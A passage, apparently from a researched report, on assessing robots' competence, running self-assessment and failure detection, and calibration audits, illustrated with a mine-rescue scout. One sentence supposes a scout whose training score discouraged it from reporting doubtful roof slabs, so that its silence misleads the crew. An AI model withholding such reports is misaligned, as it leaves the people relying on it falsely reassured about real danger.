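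The choice of simulator also affects how well simulated results match physical ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 runs on a physical robot, using five policies. The average correlation between simulated and physical rankings was 0.70 for the best simulator, REALM, and 0.40 for the worst. On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most, followed by changes of layout. Only REALM reproduced that order, while in another simulator layout changes reduced success the most. Each physical success rate came from only five runs per task and type of change, so the rankings are uncertain.

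*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports the most important result for a safety assessor. Simulation revealed about two thirds of the changes that made the physical robot leave its permitted area. The other 28 changes had looked harmless in simulation, possibly because the simulator left out friction, lighting, sensor noise or something else.

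Simulation is most useful for finding problems to investigate, because a machine that succeeds in simulation may still be unsafe. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator, found potentially unsafe behaviours in it, and reproduced them on physical robots. Sparrow and colleagues recommend this kind of search for autonomous systems, but warn that it may not be enough.

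### Changing one factor at a time

To find out which changes matter for the scout, the assessor chooses a task, an ordinary condition and a list of factors to vary, such as smoke, darkness and wet floor. The assessor runs the scout in the ordinary condition, then repeats the same runs with one factor changed, restoring that factor before changing the next. For each factor, the assessor measures how much the success rate drops. The repeated runs should have the same starting points and the same loose panels, because otherwise a drop caused by a harder panel could be mistaken for an effect of smoke.

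Fires change several factors at once. If the factors acted separately, each would multiply the success rate by its own fraction. Suppose a scout succeeds 95 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 76 percent of the time in smoke alone or darkness alone. Each factor cuts its success rate by a fifth, so in dark smoke it should succeed about 61 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of six factors, and it consistently did worse than this kind of multiplication predicts. In the mine, the scout's lamp might light up the smoke and blind its camera, which would not happen in dark, clear air or in a well-lit, smoky gallery. The assessor can also test the most worrying pairs, but not every combination.

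It is also hard to guess which factors belong on the list. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a physical robot arm to grasp objects. The arm succeeded about 65 percent of the time, and a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10 percent.

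Majumdar and colleagues developed a system, RoboART, to predict such drops without running the robot in the changed conditions. Its inputs are the policy, the policy's ordinary success rate, a list of factors and photographs from ordinary runs. It also needs access to the policy's internal representation, which is the set of numbers the policy converts each image into.

For each factor, an image-editing model alters the photographs, for example by adding a person beside the table. A second model compares the edited pictures with the original, keeps the best and rejects inaccurate ones, until there are about 100 for each factor. RoboART then runs them through the policy and measures how far each one's numbers lie from those of the most similar ordinary pictures. It flags a picture as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it sets so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged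 roughly matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. For a policy that succeeds 65 percent of the time, it flags about 35 percent of them. The prediction for a changed condition is then

predicted success = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged.

If RoboART flags 90 out of 100 pictures with a different table height, it predicts 10 percent success.

The researchers checked these predictions in more than 500 physical runs, with two policies and twelve factors. The predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of that error is noise, because each measured rate came from only about 20 runs. Even so, the predictions are too rough for deciding whether a scout meets a 90 percent pass mark, though they are good enough for choosing what to test or practise next. The researchers collected about an hour of extra training data in each of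 the three conditions with the worst predictions, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

RoboART depends on the assumption that a policy fails when its input looks unusual to it. It can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and when it edits the lighting, it doesn't change the shadows. For the scout, the worst case might be a shaft filled with still water. If the picture resembles ordinary wet floor, RoboART will predict the usual rate of success. The scout would also miss the shaft if it ran this check on live images as it walked.

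### Scoring tasks by what they demand

Hernández-Orallo, Burden, Zhou and colleagues start from the task rather than from the change in conditions. Someone scores each task for how much it demands of several abilities, and a statistical model estimates the machine's level of each ability from its successes and failures. These levels form a capability profile. To predict the result on an untried task, the assessor scores its demands and compares them with the profile.

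Most tasks need several abilities at once, so a single failure doesn't show which one was lacking. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) solves this by combining results from tasks with different demands. Say the scout fails to cross rubble in thick smoke. It may have seen too little or lost its footing, and at first the two explanations are equally likely. The assessor then sends it over the same rubble in clear air, and it gets across. If a scout with bad footing would manage that 20 percent of the time and one with good footing 90 percent, the probability that bad footing caused the failure drops from 50 percent to

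0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 percent,

and poor vision becomes the likelier cause. The paper's models, called measurement layouts, make such inferences about many abilities together. Somebody has to decide beforehand which abilities each demand calls on.

One simple way to turn a profile into a forecast is to give a machine with ability *a* a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)) of meeting a demand *d*. The probability is one half when ability and demand are equal. Suppose the scout has level 3 for vision and level 5 for footing, and a new gallery demands level 4 for both. The scout has a 27 percent chance of seeing well enough and a 73 percent chance of keeping its footing. If it needs both, and the two chances are independent, it succeeds about 20 percent of the time.

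*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies the idea to common AI benchmarks, using 18 scoring guides. It reports that the demand scores predict success well on unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. Language models can do the scoring, as in *Scales++* (2025), where one rates each question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation.

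This is good evidence about AI systems that answer questions, but not yet about a robot in a mine. Somebody would have to write scales for rating smoke, heat and footing, and check that two raters give the same gallery the same scores.

Capability profiles also assume that whatever people rate as more demanding is harder for the machine, which isn't always true. In one test by Chen and colleagues, seven policies lost some or all of the readings of the arm's own position. Four did about as well with no readings as with nine tenths of them, and some did slightly better. The assumption would also fail for a scout that finds hairline cracks but walks into plastic sheets. Its success with cracks would earn it a high score for vision, so the profile would wrongly predict that it could avoid the sheets.

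### Querying the machine in chosen situations

A crew leader may prefer a plain description of what the scout can do, what it needs in order to do it and what might happen. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023), by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, presents QACE, an algorithm that produces such descriptions by putting a machine in chosen situations and recording its responses. QACE is designed for machines whose actions can have more than one outcome.

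QACE needs a list of capabilities, such as crossing a gallery, and a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the floor is wet. It also needs to run the machine's policy from chosen starting situations, which it does in simulation. For each pair of capability and fact, it considers three possible rules: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It picks two of these rules and constructs a situation in which they imply incompatible results, so the machine's response eliminates at least one of them.

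QACE could test whether the scout needs a dry floor, for example, by placing the simulated scout in front of a wet gallery with no other obstacle. If the scout crosses, it doesn't need a dry floor. Ten capabilities and 20 facts make 200 pairs, so if two queries settle each pair, about 400 queries are enough. Trying every combination of the 20 facts would take more than a million situations for each capability.

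QACE then estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it occurred. If the scout fell in 6 out of 40 crossings of wet floor, the estimate is 15 percent. The crew gets a readable entry: the scout can cross a wet gallery if there is no rubble, and it reaches the far side 85 percent of the time and falls 15 percent of the time.

The reduction in queries depends on treating a requirement as a list of facts that must all hold. A scout that can handle smoke or darkness alone, but not both together, doesn't fit such a list. If the list records whether the floor is wet but not how deep the water is, a puddle and a flooded shaft get the same entry. An outcome that never occurred gets an estimate of zero, although 40 crossings without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to about 7 percent. Because the queries run in simulation, the description may be accurate for the simulated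 scout but wrong for the physical one.

### Comparing machines with each other and with people

A mine operator may want to choose between two scouts, or between a scout and a rescuer with a hammer. Some methods support such comparisons better than others.

| Method | What an assessor can compare | What it assumes about the unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one factor at a time | Machines that face the same changes at the same strengths, and people where the change affects them too | It consists of listed changes whose joint effect is predictable |
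| Predicting from edited pictures | Predicted success rates of different machines, but not the distances behind them | Whatever makes it dangerous also makes it look unusual to the policy |
| Capability profile | Machines and people, if the scales describe only the task | Its demands lie on the existing scales, and higher demands are harder |
| Query-based model | Machines with the same lists of capabilities and facts | The listed facts describe everything that matters |

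The capability profile is best suited to comparing machines with people, but only if difficulty is not defined by how well particular machines perform. Fei and colleagues sorted their 10,030 tasks into five levels according to how often four chosen policies succeeded. A level 5 task is therefore hard for those four policies, but it might be easy for a person or a later policy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates the demands of the task itself, so its levels do not depend on how well any one group performs.

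Even if an autonomous scout matches a rescuer's score for vision, the crew has less reason to trust it in untested conditions, because it may lack easier skills that they can assume she has.

### Excluding a condition or testing it

Sometimes none of these methods covers a condition. Perhaps no simulator reproduces steam in a mine, the editing model draws it badly, and nobody has written a scale for it. The assessor can then test the scout in steam or exclude steam from the operating envelope.

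Suppose 10 percent of the stretches on a mission are full of steam, for which there is no test result, and the rest are clear or smoky in the 70/30 proportion. The overall success rate is then 76 percent if the scout always fails in steam and 86 percent if it always succeeds. If a failure causes only a few minutes' delay, both figures may be acceptable and the assessor can leave the question open. If a missed slab can kill, the average is not enough, because it doesn't measure the risk to people standing under the roof in steam.

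Excluding an untested condition works only if somebody can recognise it in time. A rescuer can see steam and stop relying on the scout, but she can't apply a rule against flooded shafts, because a flooded shaft looks like a wet floor. The rule has to exclude all standing water, which also keeps the scout out of harmless puddles. Waymo similarly barred its cars from places and times where floods were likely, which also ruled out many dry journeys.

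The crew also needs another way to do the job when a condition is excluded, and the average time and risk this adds depend on how often the condition occurs. If steam occurs on one mission in 50 and sounding the roof by hand then takes ten minutes, excluding steam adds an average of 12 seconds per mission, plus the risk to the person sounding the roof. Building a steam-filled test gallery would be hard to justify. But a rescue scout that had to stay out of smoke would be useless at most fires, so the assessor has to test it in smoke.

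If a simulator covers the condition, the assessor can start such tests in simulation. Repeated failures there may be reason enough to exclude the condition. If the scout succeeds in simulation, physical trials come next, in a gallery where nobody stands under the roof or within the scout's reach. Until the assessor has those results, the crew should treat any roof that the scout reports on in that condition as unchecked.

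## Having the machine report its own competence

An assessor finishes testing before the crew goes in, but smoke can thicken afterwards, and the scout usually meets it first. If the scout could estimate its own chance of success and radio that to the crew leader, the leader would know when to have somebody sound the roof by hand. This estimate is called a self-assessment. The machine makes it before or during the job, using its own sensors and its own model of the task, whereas an outside assessor builds a capability profile in advance.

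### What DARPA wanted

In January 2019 DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme for learning systems that would keep assessing their own performance and report it to the people working with them. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives an example from the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou. A passenger must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects with 90 percent accuracy in those conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts.

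Suppose the experienced car was right 900 times out of 1,000 and the newer one 98 times out of 99. With 95 percent confidence, the experienced car's accuracy is between about 88 and 92 percent, and the newer car's is above 94 percent. The newer car is the better choice if its 99 attempts took place on nights like this one. If they all took place on one well-lit street, the passenger has much less reason to trust that estimate tonight.

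A competence statement was therefore meant to contain more than a success rate. DARPA's *CAML* describes systems that would each identify what they had learned to do, the conditions in which they had learned it, the strategy they used, and the situations in which that strategy applied. The scout might report that it inspects roofs by camera, that it trained in clear air and light smoke, and that the present smoke is thicker than any it trained in.

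The defence company BAE Systems built software called MindfuL for the programme. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes how it works. During training, MindfuL sorts features of the surroundings into topics such as "dark" or "rain" and stores how well the learning system performed in each situation. In use, it compares the current sensor data with this memory, predicts a competence score, and alerts the operator if the surroundings differ significantly from past ones. It measures the difference as a relative entropy, which in its standard form is

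D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a topic's share of the current surroundings and *q* its share of past experience. If the scout's practice was 80 percent clear, 15 percent dark and 5 percent smoky, and its present surroundings are 20, 20 and 60 percent, D is about 1.27. It would be 0 if the proportions matched.

BAE's Julia Filiberti said the same comparison could reveal a damaged sensor, because the damage makes familiar places look new. That would help when dust coats the scout's camera, though the crew would still have to check whether the camera or the tunnel had changed. The article relies on the company's own claims and gives no rate of missed or false alerts. Testing at the time focused on classifying images and identifying objects. DARPA now lists CAML as complete, but its programme page gives no results, so the evidence has to come from research papers. Some of the most detailed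 are by a group around the University of Colorado Boulder, which also received DARPA funding.

### Five factors

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the Colorado framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. "Self-confidence" here means a computed score. The framework scores each step a robot takes to turn an order into action.

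| Factor | What it scores | In the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | How well the robot translated the order into a task | Whether "check the left gallery" became the gallery the crew leader meant |
| Model quality | How well the robot's model of the world matches what it observes | Whether the rockfall is where the scout's map puts it |
| Solver quality | How close its planning method comes to a trusted one | Whether a slower planner would have found a safer route |
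| Expected outcome | How far the plan is likely to exceed or fall short of what the user requires | Whether the report will arrive before the crew needs it |
| Past experience | How expected and actual results compared on similar tasks | Whether the scout did as well as it forecast in earlier smoky galleries |

In one of the group's papers, the list has "model validity" in place of solver quality. In 2022 the researchers had methods for only two factors, solver quality and expected outcome. To score solver quality, they run a slow, trusted planner on many known tasks and train a model to predict how well that planner would do on a new one. The robot then compares its own quick plan with that prediction. Both methods assumed that the other factors were ideal, including a perfect model of the task.

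### From simulated runs to a score

To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates the task many times in its world model, and the user sets the worst acceptable result, *x*\*. For each simulated result *x*, the robot measures how far it lies above or below that limit, and averages the two kinds of margin separately:

U = average of max(*x* − *x*\*, 0), L = average of max(*x*\* − *x*, 0).

The assessment is the ratio U/L. This ratio has no upper limit, so the researchers rescale it. A simple way is U/(U + L), which runs from 0 to 1. Generalized Outcome Assessment, a later version, applies the comparison to anything the user can rank, such as driving time or the number of craters hit.

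Suppose the crew needs a gallery checked within ten minutes. In seven of ten simulated runs the scout finishes two minutes early, and in the other three it finishes four minutes late. Then U = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, L = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the score is 1.4/2.6, or 0.54. If the three late runs were only one minute late, L would fall to 0.3 and the score would rise to 0.82, even though the scout would still be on time in seven runs out of ten.

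The score is therefore not a probability of success, and a crew leader who reads 0.82 as "82 percent likely" will be wrong. This mistake is harder to notice when the score is put into words, as on the scale the Colorado group later used, where 0.54 is "fair confidence" and 0.82 is "very good confidence". *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) discusses variants, such as raising the margins to a higher power, which gives large misses more weight. It may be right to count minutes when a report is late, but the crew would probably prefer the plain probability when the risk is a missed slab.

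Running too few simulations can also make the scout's reported confidence too high. If the scout would fail one run in ten, ten simulations will contain no failure about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). L is then zero, and the scout reports complete confidence.

### Reassessing when the world departs from the forecast

A score from before the mission goes out of date when part of the roof comes down. The robot could repeat its simulations continuously, but they take too long. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, have the robot repeat them only when its observations depart from the model's predictions. The test statistic is the surprise index, the total probability of all events that the model considered less likely than the one observed:

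SI(*e*) = Σ *p*(*x*) over all *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*).

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. An index near 0 means the observation was very unexpected. Suppose the scout's model gives a 60 percent chance of seeing no rockfalls ahead, 30 percent of one, 8 percent of two and 2 percent of three. The index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 if the scout sees one rockfall and 0.02 if it sees two. The researchers calculated the index for each quantity they monitored and triggered a new assessment when the lowest index fell below 0.05.

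They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to carry cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust interfered with its movement. One version picked its destination at random. Another assessed all three destinations once, at the start, and chose the highest-scoring one. A third, event-triggered version could also reassess on the way and change its destination. Each version made 100 attempts with obstacles that stayed put and 100 with obstacles that moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

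Both assessing robots made significantly more deliveries than the random one when the obstacles were still, and they did about equally well. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered robot made more deliveries than the other two. Judging from the test statistics, the choice of method explained about 23 percent of the variation in deliveries in each environment. In a second experiment, the robot's score fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. The rise is useful to a crew, who would otherwise keep sounding the roof by hand after the smoke had cleared.

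The test was favourable because the robot's world model was a copy of the simulated world except for the positions of the obstacles. The robot could also see ten squares in every direction, which gave it time to notice a crater before driving into it.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested a physical wheeled robot in a laboratory. The index was lower when the robot drove over sandbags missing from its model, or met an unexpected cardboard box, than when its model included the sandbags. In ten demonstrations, the robot stopped at a box and reported "very bad confidence", then reported "very good confidence" once a supervisor had driven it around the box. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but not that an ordinary operator would use the reports well. The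 obstacles also carried printed tags that identified them to the camera.

In the paper's simulations, checking an observation took 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment averaged 46 seconds. A rescue crew under a bad roof may not have 46 seconds. A more sensitive trigger gave more accurate scores but used more computing time, and it would produce more false triggers. Even with a perfect model, the index for a continuously varying quantity would fall below 0.05 in about one check in 20, or three times a minute if the robot checks every second and the checks are independent. If the crew were told to stop at each trigger and wait for the new score, they would also stop for all the false triggers.

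### What people do with the reports

In an online study by Israelsen, 255 people each decided 40 times whether to send out a simulated delivery truck. Israelsen and Ahmed report that seeing an outcome score, a solver-quality score or both had a strong positive effect on people's total score. Seeing these scores had a weaker effect on the trust people reported and almost none on how long they took to decide. The summary gives no effect sizes.

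In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot past craters to a goal, and could drive it by hand or let it drive itself. Some had a competent robot, while others had one that chose its moves at random half the time. Before a mission, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants this rating came from 100 simulated runs, and for others it was drawn at random. All participants also did missions without a report.

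| Comparison | Failed missions | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based report against no report | Fewer (V = 0.22) | No significant change (*d* of roughly 0.1 or less) |
| Competent robot against erratic robot | Fewer (V = 0.35) | Higher (*d* = 1.0 for reliability, 1.13 for capability) |

V measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations. The *d* for the reports is an estimate from the published test statistics. The researchers call a V of 0.22 moderate, though by the usual convention it falls between small and medium. They also counted 904 missions as separate observations although each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

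The reports changed what people did more than what they said they felt. People drove more of the route by hand when the report was poor. They also abandoned more missions when they had a report than when they had none.

Participants also tended to follow reports drawn at random. A crew may do the same with a scout whose self-assessment is bad, so the assessor should check the reports before anyone receives them. Checking could catch errors like the one in the paper's printed formula, which can't produce the negative half of its scale with the threshold used in the study, presumably because of a misprint.

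### Robots that ask for help

A robot can turn a low self-assessment into a request for help. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, have a robot compare what its camera sees with the places it has seen before. If *d* is the distance to the most similar one, the probability that the robot knows the place is

P(known) = exp(−*d*²/*S*²).

The researchers used a large collection of photographs to set *S* so that a typical pair of neighbouring scenes, such as a park and a forest, gives a probability of 50 percent. At twice the distance between such a pair, the probability drops to about 6 percent. When the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in that scene and stores the answer.

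The demonstration used images that a robot had recorded in an office building, where its task was to find people. A person confirmed that the robot did this well in the first corridor, and the method then treated other corridors as safe without prompting the person again. It did prompt the person at a laboratory, where desks hid people, and the person reported that the robot did badly there. The demonstration includes no error rates. The method also needs a person who can judge the robot's competence on sight, and it assumes that places that look alike are alike, so it would miss the flooded shaft just as RoboART would.

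Another approach takes the supervisor into account. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The human-robot team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and −4 if it failed. On hard items the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average.

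The researchers estimated from 33 people's behaviour that a supervisor with high trust lets the robot attempt a hard item 94 percent of the time, and one with low trust 43 percent. An attempt is therefore worth about 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one, while asking is always worth 1. If *b* is the probability that trust is high, asking is better when 1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51*b*) is less than 1, which means *b* is below about 0.73. The researchers' full calculation gave the same threshold.

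In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked. People gave higher trust ratings to the robot that asked, and the median score with it was 84, compared with 69 with the other. The study had no robot that asked about every hard item, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from asking and how much from estimating trust. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking can restore low trust, but their estimate of the probability that this happens is 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, which is compatible with no effect.

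This rule would work badly for the scout. The robot was equally likely to fail on a hard item whether or not its supervisor trusted it, so the supervisor could not judge its chance of success on that item from a request for help. It also made the fewest requests when people trusted it most, which is when a warning could do the most good. A crew would need the robot to ask for help according to the danger ahead.

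### Detecting failure while the machine works

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, such as the π0.5 policy from the LIBERO tests. These are large neural networks that developers train first on images and text and then on robot demonstrations. They produce a short sequence of movements at a time. They usually have no separate world model to simulate the task with, so researchers look for signs of failure in the network's internal numbers or in the movements it produces.

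*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines both. One part measures how unusual the model's internal numbers are compared with those from training. The other checks whether successive movement plans agree where they overlap, since an erratic robot keeps changing its plan. Neither part needs examples of failure. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's internals, and its monitor matched or outperformed monitors that used a separate vision-language model to watch the robot.

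*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a failure detector trained only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because an alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the load. The researchers used an AI model to mark when things went wrong in videos of 3,180 runs. The detector adds about 0.12 milliseconds to each step and also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp.

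The researchers compared detectors by the share of failures each one caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Flagging runs at random would score at most 20 percent. VLA-TuG scored 67.8 percent on familiar simulated tasks and 39.0 percent on simulated tasks that required a skill missing from its training. On a physical robot, it scored 47.6 percent on familiar tasks and 25.8 percent on unfamiliar ones. The last score was the best of the detectors tested there, but only a little better than chance.

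VLA-TuG's alarm threshold is statistically guaranteed, with 90 percent confidence, to limit false alarms and catch at least a chosen share of failures in time. If the data can't support both targets, the method sets no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. The guarantee covers only runs like those used to set the threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of the runs that had a threshold, compared with at most 21 percent of runs for older methods. The 86 percent is a rough figure because it must represent six runs out of seven.

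A crew also needs to know how often an alarm is right, and that depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose the scout misjudges 5 percent of roof stretches, and a detector catches 80 percent of those errors but also flags 20 percent of correct judgements. The share of alarms that are real is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 percent.

Podolinsky and colleagues calculated guaranteed minimums of 58 to 71 percent for the share of their robots' alarms that would be correct. With false-alarm limits of 10 percent or more, the higher figure is possible only if at least about a fifth of the runs fail. If the same detector were used on a machine that failed less often, a larger share of its alarms would be false. The crew could then learn to ignore the detector, even though it caught errors as reliably as before.

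### Auditing the reports

The assessor can check a machine's forecasts the way people check a weather forecaster's. Suppose the scout gave each of 40 missions a 90 percent chance of success, and 30 succeeded. That is 75 percent, so the scout was overconfident by 15 percentage points. If its forecasts had been right, 30 or fewer successes would have happened only about once in 200 times. Six successes in eight missions would leave the same 15-point gap, but correct forecasts would produce a result at least that bad about 19 percent of the time. The assessor therefore needs enough missions at each level of confidence, not just in total.

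The Brier score summarises such a record in one number. For each mission, the assessor subtracts the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast and squares the difference. The score is the average, and lower is better. For the overconfident scout it is

(30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 40 = 0.21.

If the scout had honestly forecast 75 percent each time, it would have scored

(30 × 0.25² + 10 × 0.75²) / 40 = 0.1875.

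The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point error.

A scout that always forecasts a 75 percent chance of success is perfectly calibrated in this record, but the crew can't use its forecasts to tell a safe mission from a dangerous one. Suppose 19 of 20 missions succeeded in clear air and 11 of 20 in smoke. A scout that forecast 95 percent in clear air and 55 percent in smoke would get a better score.

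| Forecasts for the same 40 missions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent every time | 15 points | 0.21 |
| 75 percent every time | None | 0.1875 |
| 95 percent in clear air, 55 percent in smoke | None | 0.1475 |

An assessor can't compute a Brier score for labels such as "good confidence", or for outcome scores that measure margins, until somebody attaches a probability to them. For labels, the assessor can group past missions by label, calculate the percentage of each group that succeeded, and give the crew that percentage with the label. If 30 of 40 missions labeled "very good confidence" succeeded, the display should show 75 percent. The assessor has to repeat the count after a software update.

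Records of real missions also leave out those that people called off because the scout's forecast was low. If those missions would have succeeded, the scout was underconfident, but the record won't show it. To check, the assessor can send the scout on some of them anyway, with no one in the gallery. The Brier score also gives unnecessary and missed warnings equal weight, so where failures can kill, the assessor should look separately at the missions the scout rated safest. Norton, Admoni and colleagues argue in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) that robots that assess their own proficiency need metrics both for themselves and for how they work with people.

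### When the machine's model is wrong

The main objection to self-assessment is that it fails where the crew needs it most. A scout whose model treats a flooded shaft as a wet floor will simulate a hundred safe crossings and report high confidence. More simulations won't help, because they all contain the same error. An audit won't reveal the error either if no earlier mission included a flooded shaft.

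Checking observations against predictions partly addresses this. The scout can detect that its feet are slipping more than the model predicted without identifying the cause. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 missions in 100, and the scout succeeds on 40 percent of those and 95 percent of the others. Its overall success rate is 89.5 percent, so if it always forecasts 95 percent, it is overconfident by 5.5 percentage points. Now add a check that flags 6 of the 10 bad missions and 5 of the 90 good ones. On the 89 missions without a flag, the scout succeeds about 92.5 percent of the time. The check removes a little over half of the overconfidence on those missions, but the crew gets no warning of the rest.

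Whether the check works depends on what the designers chose to monitor and how early the observations differ from the predictions. The delivery robot could detect craters from ten squares away, but at the shaft the camera image matches the prediction until the scout steps in the water. Flagging a difference also doesn't correct the model. The laboratory robot could add a tagged box to its simulation and produce a sensible new score, but a scout whose model doesn't include steam would flag the steam and then repeat its simulations without it. Conlon and colleagues name the world model as the method's first difficulty, because a simple one may give inaccurate scores and a realistic one is hard to build and run.

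Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, have the robot monitor whether the assumptions behind its design still hold. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second assessment that judges whether the robot's first prediction is correct. The second assessment could catch kinds of errors the robot has made before, but it may well miss new kinds, as the first did. VLA-TuG's drop on unfamiliar tasks is a reason to expect this.

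A crew can allow for this by treating reports of low and high confidence differently. If the scout reports low confidence or an unfamiliar setting, the crew stops relying on it, and a false alarm delays them somewhat. If it reports high confidence, they may rely on it only in conditions that the assessor has already approved. The scout's reports can then only narrow its operating envelope during a mission. A scout that has lost its radio link sends no warnings, so the crew should treat a missing report as a report of low confidence.

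## Training the crew to anticipate the machine

A rescuer who walks behind the scout can't read a report before each step it takes, so she has to know already that it may set off again when radio contact returns, or swing its legs after a fall. She predicts these actions from a mental model, her working idea of how the machine behaves. Rescuers form such models of one another over years of shared work, but a crew may get only a few days with the scout before its first fire.

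### How a mental model forms

People tend to interpret actions as aimed at a goal. If the scout turns toward the left gallery, a rescuer infers that it will inspect that gallery. If she already knows it will go there, she expects it to take the shortest way. In both cases she assumes that the scout pursues its goal efficiently, an assumption psychologists call the principle of rational action.

This assumption can mislead her when the scout's training score rewarded something other than what she thinks its goal is. For instance, if the score discouraged the scout from reporting doubtful slabs, it may say nothing about one, and she may wrongly take its silence to mean the slab is safe.

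Experience can correct a person's mental model of a machine. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites research in which people learned to anticipate an agent after seeing enough examples, though they never fully anticipated some of its behaviour. But routine runs mostly show decisions that don't affect anyone's safety. Suppose a bad choice could hurt somebody in one of every 200 decisions. A rescuer who watches 100 decisions has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one of these (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). She would have to watch about 600 for a 95 percent chance, and what she saw might involve a rockfall when the next danger is water.

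### Showing the decisions that matter

In 2018 two research groups published ways for a computer to pick out the informative moments. Both use Q-values. For each action available in a situation, the Q-value estimates the total future reward if the machine takes that action and then follows its policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation as

highest Q-value − lowest Q-value.

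In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the average Q-value, rather than the lowest, from the highest, and call a situation critical if the result exceeds a threshold. If the scout's options at a dry junction are worth 10, 9 and 9, the junction scores 1 by Amir and Amir's measure and 0.67 by this one. At the edge of an open shaft, stopping might be worth 10, turning back 8 and walking on −90, which gives scores of 100 and 34. The measures diverge when a machine has many options. If nine actions are worth 10 and one is worth −90, the first score is still 100 but the second is only 10. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure can select a moment because of an action the machine would never consider.

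The program ran 50 simulated games of Pac-Man and saved the five most important moments as 40-step clips. A variant compared each new moment with the most similar clip it had already saved, so that the five clips wouldn't all show the same danger. Forty people recruited online then judged three computer players, which differed in training and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They watched clips of two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf.

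The odds of choosing the better player were 12 times as high with the important moments as with the opening clips of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, a 2.4-fold increase in the odds would raise a 70 percent success rate to about 85 percent. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with the important moments as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the more varied selection.

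The opening clips misled people most when the players differed most in skill, apparently because the best player took risks early and looked likely to lose soon. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. In one comparison, they chose better with clips of important moments than with random clips but felt no more confident. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a crew's feeling that it knows the scout as evidence that it does.

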